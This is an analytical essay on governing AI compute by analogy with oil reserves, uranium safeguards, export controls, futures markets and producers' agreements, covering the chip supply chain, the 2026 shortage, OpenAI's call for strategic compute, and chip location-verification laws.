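# Lessons from oil, uranium and rare earth regimes for governing AI compute

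## AI compute, strategic commodities and the four tools

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. In recent years governments have begun to treat these chips much like oil, uranium and rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and weapons). The United States restricts which countries may buy the best chips, and other governments subsidise factories or buy chips for their own researchers. For the older commodities, states and producers settled on four tools: emergency reserves, quotas, futures markets and producers' agreements. Somebody has now proposed or begun each of these for compute.

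People draw different lessons from the history of strategic commodities. Some want their country to secure compute as oil importers secure oil. Others want states to control who gets it, as they do with uranium. Still others see chip supply as a way to set the pace of AI, while sceptics think the comparison is misleading. They disagree partly because their aims differ. A commodity tool succeeds if it steadies the price of oil or enriches the oil's owners, but whether it would make AI safer has to be judged separately.

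### From chips to GPU-hours

An AI chip is a processor built for neural networks, which require huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many of them at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI. One chip is of little use to the developer of a large model, so operators install thousands in a data centre, connect them with fast networks, and supply power and cooling.

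Most customers then buy computing time, measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour, and unused hours cannot be saved for later. Developers measure computing work in operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers have usually used for training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that peak, so one GPU-hour yields roughly 1.4 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations, very large by the standards of 2024, therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or about 100,000 chips running for a month.

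Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given number of operations yields, rises as methods improve. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched the performance of GPT-4 in late 2024 for about a tenth of the training cost, thanks to better algorithms and better chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives this example and concludes that compute is no less important as a result, because developers use the savings to build larger models and serve more users.

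*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government might turn to compute before the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models. A cluster of thousands of chips draws so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, inspectors can count them and measure their capabilities, and very few companies can make them.

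### The installed stock and the yearly flow

The stock of compute is all the chips in existence at a given moment, and the flow is the number of new chips added in a year. Rules on sales affect the flow, while rules on how people may use their chips affect the stock.

Chips differ greatly in power, so simply counting them is a poor measure of total computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

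Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that, by this measure, chip companies had sold the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install chips. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. These are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Most of the 90% intervals in the sales data span a factor of about two, and the database omits smaller chipmakers and does not subtract retired chips.

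Sixteen million H100-equivalents provide at most 140 billion GPU-hours a year. The run of 10^26 operations described above would use about 0.05% of that.

AI computing capacity is growing exceptionally fast compared with any commodity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth in quarterly additions has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If additions keep growing at that rate through the end of 2026, total capacity will finish the year above 50 million H100-equivalents.

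Even this may understate what the chips can do. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. The H100-equivalent measures only raw arithmetic, but serving a model to users also depends on memory and the links between chips.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so two thirds of the compute at the end of that year had been on the market for less than twelve months. A condition on new sales starting that January would have covered most of the world's compute by December. A complete stop to sales, however, would only freeze capacity at its current level, because the chips already in place last for several years and would go on training and running models.

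### The supply chain and who controls it

Making the most advanced chips begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it.

Most AI chip designers own no factories and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures to other firms' designs, to fabricate their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the market research firm TrendForce. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to 蘇's report on the same data for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These figures cover chips of every kind, including old and simple ones, but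 IAPS puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%.

An AI chip also needs memory beside it that supplies data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to 蘇, memory of all kinds was scarce by mid-2026.

In chip design, the degree of concentration depends on what one counts. IAPS puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80–95%. Google, its main competitor, long rented out its own chips (TPUs) rather than selling them, so sales figures miss most of Google's output. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks designers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025. By that measure, Nvidia has 65.5%, with 2.96 million H100-equivalents, and Google has 976,000. AMD (226,000), Amazon (221,000) and China's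 Huawei (132,000) shipped far less. Google's position has since strengthened. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records shipments of about 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s and double the quarter before. A government that wants to act through chip designers can therefore no longer rely on Nvidia alone.

Most of the finished chips go to a few cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Owners and users are often different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, rent most of the compute they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal transferred this capacity without moving any chips.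 Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's supply between them at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, scientific models and other uses.

Of the computing power added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, counting the chips that China makes itself.

The compute supply chain is most concentrated at the top, but concentration does not always make a stage useful for governance. ASML can deny a country the means to make advanced chips, but it cannot tell which chips made with its machines will train a dangerous model. TSMC's most advanced lines make both iPhone processors and AI chips. A cloud company has a smaller share of its market but a much better view of its customers.

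### What makes a good strategic

Politicians call many things strategic, often because they want public money for them. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe define the word more strictly. In their theory, a good is strategic when it has a large externality (a gain or loss that falls on the nation rather than the buyer or seller) and nations are rivals over that externality. Private firms will then provide too little of the good or guard it too weakly, and a defence ministry that looks after its own needs will not make up the difference.

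Military purchases of semiconductors amount to perhaps 2–3% of the civilian market, according to the Baker Institute (2025) at Rice University, and even during recent wars the US armed forces used less than 3% of the refined oil products that the country consumed. A defence ministry could secure all the oil and chips its forces need, and the country could still lose a long war because its civilian economy ran short of them.

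Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which such externalities arise.

The cumulative logic applies where scale, experience and high entry costs reinforce an early lead. Rare earth refining is one example, because many countries have ore but China built up the plants and the skill. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that China now has 80–90% of the world's refining of rare earths, silicon and gallium. Chip fabrication follows the same pattern. Revenue from each generation of TSMC's factories pays for the next, and engineers learn how to build it by working on the current one, so a well-funded latecomer still lacks the experience.

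Under the infrastructure logic, a good matters because it raises output across the whole economy and the armed forces, while its makers capture only part of the benefit. Steel did this through its use in railways, ships and machine tools. Compute may do it on a larger scale if AI agents become reliable, since a country could then use chips to do many kinds of office and research work. This part of the case for chips rests more on that forecast than on present experience.

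The dependency logic concerns supplies that another state can cut off and that have no ready substitute. Oil is the standard case. The American embargo of 1941 deprived Japan of fuel it could not replace. With chips, the dependence runs in several directions. American AI companies depend on factories in Taiwan, and Chinese ones have lost access to the best American designs. In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

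Few goods fit all three descriptions as well as advanced chips do, and each description calls for a different policy. Dependence is a reason to hold reserves and find second suppliers, a cumulative lead is a reason to protect know-how, and a benefit that spreads through the economy is a reason to allow wide access. None of the three covers the main reason states control uranium, which is that some uses of it could kill a great many people. A government with that worry may want less of the good in the world, including less for itself.

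### Reserve, quota, futures and cartel

An emergency reserve is a stock, or a right to capacity, kept for when supply fails or demand jumps. After Arab producers cut off oil in 1973, the main importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, which requires net-importing members to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. A buffer stock is meant to keep a good's price within a band. Its manager buys when the good is cheap and sells when it is expensive, as the tin-trading nations did for decades. The "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues describe doesn't closely resemble either, since a public buyer would take most new AI chips and release them at a rate it chooses.

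A quota is a limit on how much anyone may produce, export, buy or use. Texas regulators restricted the output of oil wells from the 1930s to halt a collapse in prices and to stop drillers from ruining shared oilfields in a race to empty them. China later set export quotas on rare earths, which it defended as conservation, but they also favoured its own manufacturers. If the authorities divide a quota into tradable permits, holders may sell any they don't need.

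Futures contracts are standard agreements, traded on an exchange, that fix the price of a good at a later date. An airline worried about rising fuel prices can lock in a price now, and an oil producer worried about falling prices can take the other side. Many contracts are settled in cash, which means one party pays the other the difference in price and nobody delivers the good. Futures spread risk and give everyone a public price to plan by, but they don't limit how much of the good exists or who can have it.

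A cartel is an agreement among producers to limit output or fix prices, normally to raise their income. The best-known cartel is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which dates from 1960 and has assigned output quotas to its members since the 1980s. A suppliers' group also consists of sellers who agree on terms, but its members are states and their motive is security. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, sets common conditions for exporting nuclear material and equipment.

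Quotas, cartels and reserves that hold goods back all make a good scarcer for a time, which raises its price. The extra income, or scarcity rent, goes to whoever holds the right to sell. Somebody therefore profits from a limit on chips even when the people who set it care only about safety.

### The safety goals

Sastry and colleagues divide the uses of compute policy into seeing what developers do, steering resources between them, and enforcing rules. They warn that a careless policy could do harm, and they disagree with one another about which measures are desirable. Their analysis and the wider debate provide five goals against which to judge a reserve, a quota, a futures market or a cartel.

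- Slowing or pausing development. A tool succeeds here if the most capable systems arrive later than they otherwise would, so that safety research and lawmaking have time to catch up.
- Keeping dangerous capability from some actors, such as hostile states, terrorists or reckless companies. The total amount of compute matters less for this than who can get hold of it.
- Seeing who is building what. Possible means include a register of AI chips and a duty on cloud companies to report very large training runs.
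- Keeping capacity for defence and safety work. Researchers at Epoch AI gave an openly available model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It worked out from them how to attack six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues describe. Defenders who want to find such holes first need compute of their own.
- Preventing concentration of power, whether in one company, one government or the body that hands out the chips.

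The goals conflict. Cutting the total supply of chips might slow development, but it would also raise prices for universities and security teams, and the richest developers could outbid them. A licensing office with enough authority to stop a reckless developer would also have a say over who may build advanced AI at all, which is the kind of power the last goal is meant to guard against. Because a run of 10^26 operations needs such a small part of the world's yearly compute, a tool that only shrinks the total supply could leave a determined, well-funded actor with all the chips it wants.

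## The case for securing supply as oil importers do

In 1973 oil importers learned that foreign suppliers could cut off a fuel their economies could not do without. The United States responded with public stocks and open markets. In 1975 it created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil in underground caverns. It ended price controls on oil in 1981, and crude oil futures began trading in New York in 1983.

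Some companies, think tanks and officials want a similar mixture for compute. They think a country must never run short of it, so the state should secure enough for its own essential work and let an open market price the rest. Few of them argue for both parts. OpenAI, for instance, argues for the government's share, while financial exchanges argue for the market.

### The chip shortage of 2026

This view gained ground in 2026 because chips ran short. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that electricity was the most common limit on new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production then became the main limit. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% by the end of the year, partly by putting off maintenance.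 Customers had already booked its next process, at 2 nanometres, through 2028.

Manufacturers had been slow to expand. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun. They remembered the pandemic, when worried customers ordered the same chips twice and left them with too many factories. Repeated booms and busts have also cut the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so their caution in 2023 limited supply in 2026. CNAS expected the shortage to last until at least the end of that year.

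Computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive. Yet CNAS found that an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The news site Semafor reported in May that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had doubled since February.

Large AI companies can usually pay such prices, but many university researchers cannot. For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave $30 million to the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing time. The largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion in the same year, roughly 23,000 times as much. CNAS asks Congress for a large increase in the programme's funding. It also wants the government to restrict the chips that companies such as Nvidia may export to China, because while supply is short, making even older designs for China uses production lines that could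 make chips for American and allied buyers.

The shortage also reached the US intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). These agencies do their secret work on networks cut off from the public internet, so they cannot just rent an ordinary data centre. They lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of power, so the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to help them catch up, which Congress still had to grant, and moved $800 million from other budgets for quicker purchases.

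The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could house the new chips, and by the time they wanted the chips, everyone else did too. Unlike in an oil embargo, nobody had cut them off, and better planning might have solved much of the problem without any reserve.

### OpenAI's letter to Congress

On 26 May 2026, four days after the report appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking them to address a shortage of "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026). Lehane defines this as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical staff for running the most advanced AI systems, so spare chips in a warehouse would not qualify. He wants the government to control this capacity, keep it secure and be able to update it as technology changes.

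His main argument is that a government has to secure computing capacity before it knows exactly what it will run. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, improve within months, while new capacity takes much longer to put in place. If a government waits for a new model before ordering the machines, the next model may arrive while the government is still preparing for the last one.

Lehane cites Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. It already had a supercomputer called Venado when OpenAI's o3 model became available, so its researchers could run o3 securely for national security work. He calls this an exception and says the government has underinvested in such machines. The example is good evidence that buying a suitable computer in advance lets a laboratory adopt a new model quickly, but it is little help in estimating how many such computers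 the country needs.

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, as protection against supply disruptions and foreign coercion, though he grants that there are "distinctions" without naming them. One is that the oil stays underground until an emergency, whereas the Venado supercomputer runs every day. Idle chips would also lose value quickly as better ones came out. He is in effect describing a permanent government fleet of computers, but he does not specify its size, its budget or who may use it in a crisis. The International Energy Agency, by contrast, requires its members to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports.

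OpenAI would gain from the plan because it sells models that would run on these machines. In the same letter, Lehane promotes Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity initiative, and a programme that gives approved defenders its strongest cyber models. The company had sought public support before. In comments to the Energy Department, OpenAI (2025) backed government "offtake and guarantees", meaning public promises to buy computing capacity or cover some of the risk of building it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI also asked the White House for a strategic reserve of the raw materials for AI systems. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres, then took the remark back.

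This doesn't make the shortage less real, since CNAS and the agencies' own difficulties also point to one. But it is a reason to be careful about how much capacity the government buys and whether rival companies' models can run on it. People who don't sell models have made a similar request. For instance, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, urges Congress to fund compute for national security, along with talent and independent evaluation of AI systems.

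### The 2021 plan for a computing reserve

Federal officials had worked out a more detailed plan five years earlier, with other emergencies in mind. In March 2020 government laboratories, universities and companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which lent supercomputers to researchers working on the virus. It had a working system for requests within a week. By late 2021 it had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects on topics such as the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies.

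The consortium was improvised, and it delayed other scientists' projects by using the machines for pandemic research. It also had no formal agreements to protect private data or inventions, so it could support only research that everyone was free to publish, which ruled out a good deal of work on treatments.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is a blueprint for doing the same thing with more preparation. The Council, which coordinates federal science policy, modeled the reserve on the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian ships and aircraft that the armed forces can call on in a crisis. Computer owners would sign agreements in advance. A small office would write the rules for activating the reserve, run at least one exercise a year and match urgent projects to suitable machines. A separate federal body would approve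 each activation.

The plan avoids leaving machines idle. An agency that needs 1,000 processors for its normal work might buy 1,200 and use all of them in ordinary times. In an emergency, it would hand over many more than the extra 200 and postpone some of its own work. The Council estimated, based on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, that 20% extra capacity would be enough. The office and the shared software would together cost about $4 million a year, so the extra machines account for nearly all the expense.

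This plan covers several points that Lehane leaves open, such as who decides and what happens between emergencies. Its weakness is that it depends on computers that others own. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, warned the planners that a crisis might knock out the machines in the reserve. A general chip shortage would cause a milder version of this problem, because owners would have less computing capacity to spare when others need it most.

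The idea has survived on a small scale. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, describes a pilot office whose members include the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Institutes of Health. It lists a December 2024 tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis, and a March 2025 workshop.

### What Washington has paid for since

On 5 June 2026, ten days after Lehane's letter, President Trump ordered a plan for the security agencies' computing needs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives officials 90 days to draw up the plan, which should include high-security AI data centres and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. It also directs agencies to write contracts so that no company can switch off or withhold an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Oil importers worried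 mainly about foreign governments, but the US government is also protecting itself against its own suppliers.

Funding has lagged behind plans. In June the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, mostly for defence. Lackey (2026), whose company sells the kind of AI software the new orders require, points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the request had no dedicated funds for it.

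Support for civilian science has been uneven. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry $2.5 billion, some of it in computing time, to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up research with AI. But both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for related work, but Congress had not passed a budget by late November. The National Science Foundation did launch a centre to widen researchers' access to computing power, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

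Some of these measures would give public bodies more compute, but none commits the government to keeping a fixed amount for emergencies, as the oil importers did with oil.

### An open market for everyone else

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a better financial market in compute, on the grounds that start-ups and academics often cannot afford the long contracts that large cloud companies require. It cited the example of commodity markets, where buyers can pay today's price or fix a price for later.

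Futures could also make it cheaper to build data centres. Suppose a small cloud company borrows money to buy chips that rent for $4 an hour, and its bank worries that the price will fall to $2. The company can sell futures at $4. If the price drops to $2, it loses $2 an hour on its rentals but gains $2 on the futures, so it can still repay the loan. An AI start-up that fears higher prices can buy these futures. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data firm Silicon Data, told Semafor that borrowing is difficult because nobody knows how to measure the risk. Two large exchange groups, CME and Intercontinental Exchange, have announced compute futures, and supporters hope for a benchmark price like West Texas crude's for oil.

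The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment on such contracts in August 2026. Its chairman, Michael Selig, went further than the exchanges' argument about risk, saying that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" (Markets Media, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives*, 2026). That is hard to believe, because American companies built their lead and were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it before the big exchanges offered any compute futures. The claim that hedging would help smaller firms borrow is more plausible, but it depends on enough large buyers and sellers taking part.

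Even with a futures market, a government that needs to be sure of its computers in a crisis has to keep a public reserve of machines that it owns or has booked beforehand. A cash-settled contract pays an agency when prices jump, but the agency may still find nobody willing to sell it GPU-hours. CNAS notes that long-term contracts already tie up so much chip production that some extra capacity is unavailable at any price.

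### Defenders, researchers and the race

Of the five safety goals, this approach best serves capacity for defence and safety work. It would help security teams that look for software flaws and give governments a secure place to test dangerous models. Public computing time would also help academics who study AI safety if somebody sets part of it aside for them, which a reserve for "national security" does not do by itself.

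The plan could well speed AI up, and it isn't meant to slow it down. TSMC and the memory makers held back investment because they feared demand would disappear. Guaranteed government purchases would ease that fear, and so would futures that let data centre owners lock in their income. In the short run, while factories are full, a public reserve mostly takes chips from other buyers. Over several years, it would encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which would give the world more AI compute than it would otherwise have.

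Critics object that the policy encourages a race. The June memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, which gives rival governments a reason to build up their own capacity. Each side may then feel pressure to use new systems before testing them properly. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), complains that the memorandum speeds up the use of AI while paying only "lip service" to civil liberties.

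Lehane replies that attackers will get these capabilities anyway, so defenders should have them first. The argument has some merit, because refusing the spy agencies their chips would hardly slow the race and could leave hospitals and power grids easier to attack. The agencies' $9 billion is little more than 1% of what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, and those companies would keep building if the government bought nothing.

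But the reply justifies only compute for defence, and Lehane wants the government to be able to run frontier AI whenever "national security and public purpose" require it. That could include breaking into other countries' networks as well as protecting its own, and a rival cannot tell from the outside which of the two a secret data centre is for. The argument for arming defenders first would be stronger if Congress reserved part of the capacity for them and let an independent body check how the agencies used it.

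## The case for controlling compute as uranium is controlled

Governments control uranium because they worry about what others might do with it, whereas oil importers worry about having too little oil. Some researchers think governments should treat AI chips like uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known version of this view. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

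Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are the scarce physical ingredient of a dangerous technology. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a much higher share. Knowledge of bomb physics spread quickly after 1945, but enriched uranium stayed hard to produce, so controlling it gave states a way to enforce treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know reliably where high-end chips are, which means tracking shipments and stocks, checking that owners really scrap their old chips, and stopping smugglers.

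*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chip controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. It predicts that the great powers will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them a decisive lead. The United States, by contrast, aims its chip controls mostly at China.

Chip control does little to stop terrorists from using a finished model. A small group would probably steal or download one instead of training its own, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their models against theft. Chip control does more to stop a state or company from training a powerful model itself.

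### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Nearly all of these states have promised to do so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Each government first declares its nuclear material to the agency and supplies the design of every plant that handles it. The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. About once a year, staff measure what is there and work out how much is missing:

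material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured uranium is rarely zero, because uranium sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap. They check the accounts by measuring a random sample of the material. Between visits, cameras record storage areas, and a broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container. The cameras and seals save inspectors from measuring everything again.

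How much inspection a plant gets depends on the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error equals ten significant quantities.

The agency also considers how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. This could take days or weeks with fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA aims to detect a loss within a month. It allows three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs chemical processing first, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

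A serious weakness of the original system was that inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and factories for enrichment equipment, and admit inspectors at a day's notice or less.

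The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

### A significant quantity of chips

Chips are easier to count than uranium, some of which gets lost in a plant's pipes. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector's count should match the owner's exactly. A register of chips would be equivalent to a state's nuclear declaration. It would start at the few factories that make advanced chips and record each time a chip is sold, moved or scrapped.

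One can also estimate a significant quantity of compute. At the rates given earlier, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year of training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 H100s for a year. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 made up about 2,000 significant quantities.

The more chips went missing, the less time inspectors would have to detect the loss. A hoard of 8,000 H100s takes a year to finish that run, while 100,000 take a month. Inspectors who came once a year might catch the smaller project just before it finished and miss the larger one.

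The nuclear figures have barely changed since the 1970s, although some critics think they are too high. The figure for chips would keep falling as algorithms become more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should revise compute limits regularly. The panel could lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with fewer operations. These revisions would account for efficiency gains, but the panel would still need a starting limit. Setting one would be harder than it is for plutonium, because physicists can calculate how much a bomb needs but nobody can calculate how many operations produce a dangerous model.

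### The trigger list and end-use licences

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member states, controls what countries can buy. Its "trigger list" names reactors, enrichment equipment, heavy water and other goods made specially for nuclear use. Before a country can buy anything on the list, its government has to promise not to use the item for a bomb, protect it from theft, accept IAEA safeguards and ask before passing it on. In 1992 the group added a second list for goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as precision machine tools. It also required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material as a condition of supply.

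The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus and cannot punish a member. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A trigger list for AI would include advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together enforce most of it, whereas the nuclear group needs far more governments. Congress is considering a more one-sided version, the MATCH Act. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules.

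Licences for chips raise a problem that uranium does not, because people can use chips in another country over the internet. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips rented them in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rule, under which overseas data centres need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. By the department's usual formula an H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is a tenth of the significant quantity for a run of 10^26 operations, though a company could try to rent just under the limit from several data centres.

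The department also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at an American server company said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed proper screening now faced a new layer of checks. Nuclear suppliers offer most countries a clearer bargain, in which a government that opens its plants to inspectors can buy reactors and fuel.

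### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Supporters of location checks hope to create a similar bargain for chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, argues that American companies could export more chips if officials could confirm where the chips went. It cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024.

A server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, which carries a signature that only that chip can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. Tim Fist, a former engineer, says in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* that this would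 identify the country a chip is in. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the chips are in the right building.

The US Chip Security Act would require some check on the location of advanced chips sold abroad. The Senate version of May 2025 gave exporters 180 days to add location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site.

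The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes already run on H100s.

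On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already accepted it, along with the MATCH Act and a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, however, neither house had voted on the final package.

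Nvidia moved first. On 30 November it said that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its chip-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no start date. The software can verify where chips are, and it covered just over 100,000 of them at the time. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of the computing power that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites itself. Unlike the IAEA, which sells no reactors, it earns money from the customers it checks.

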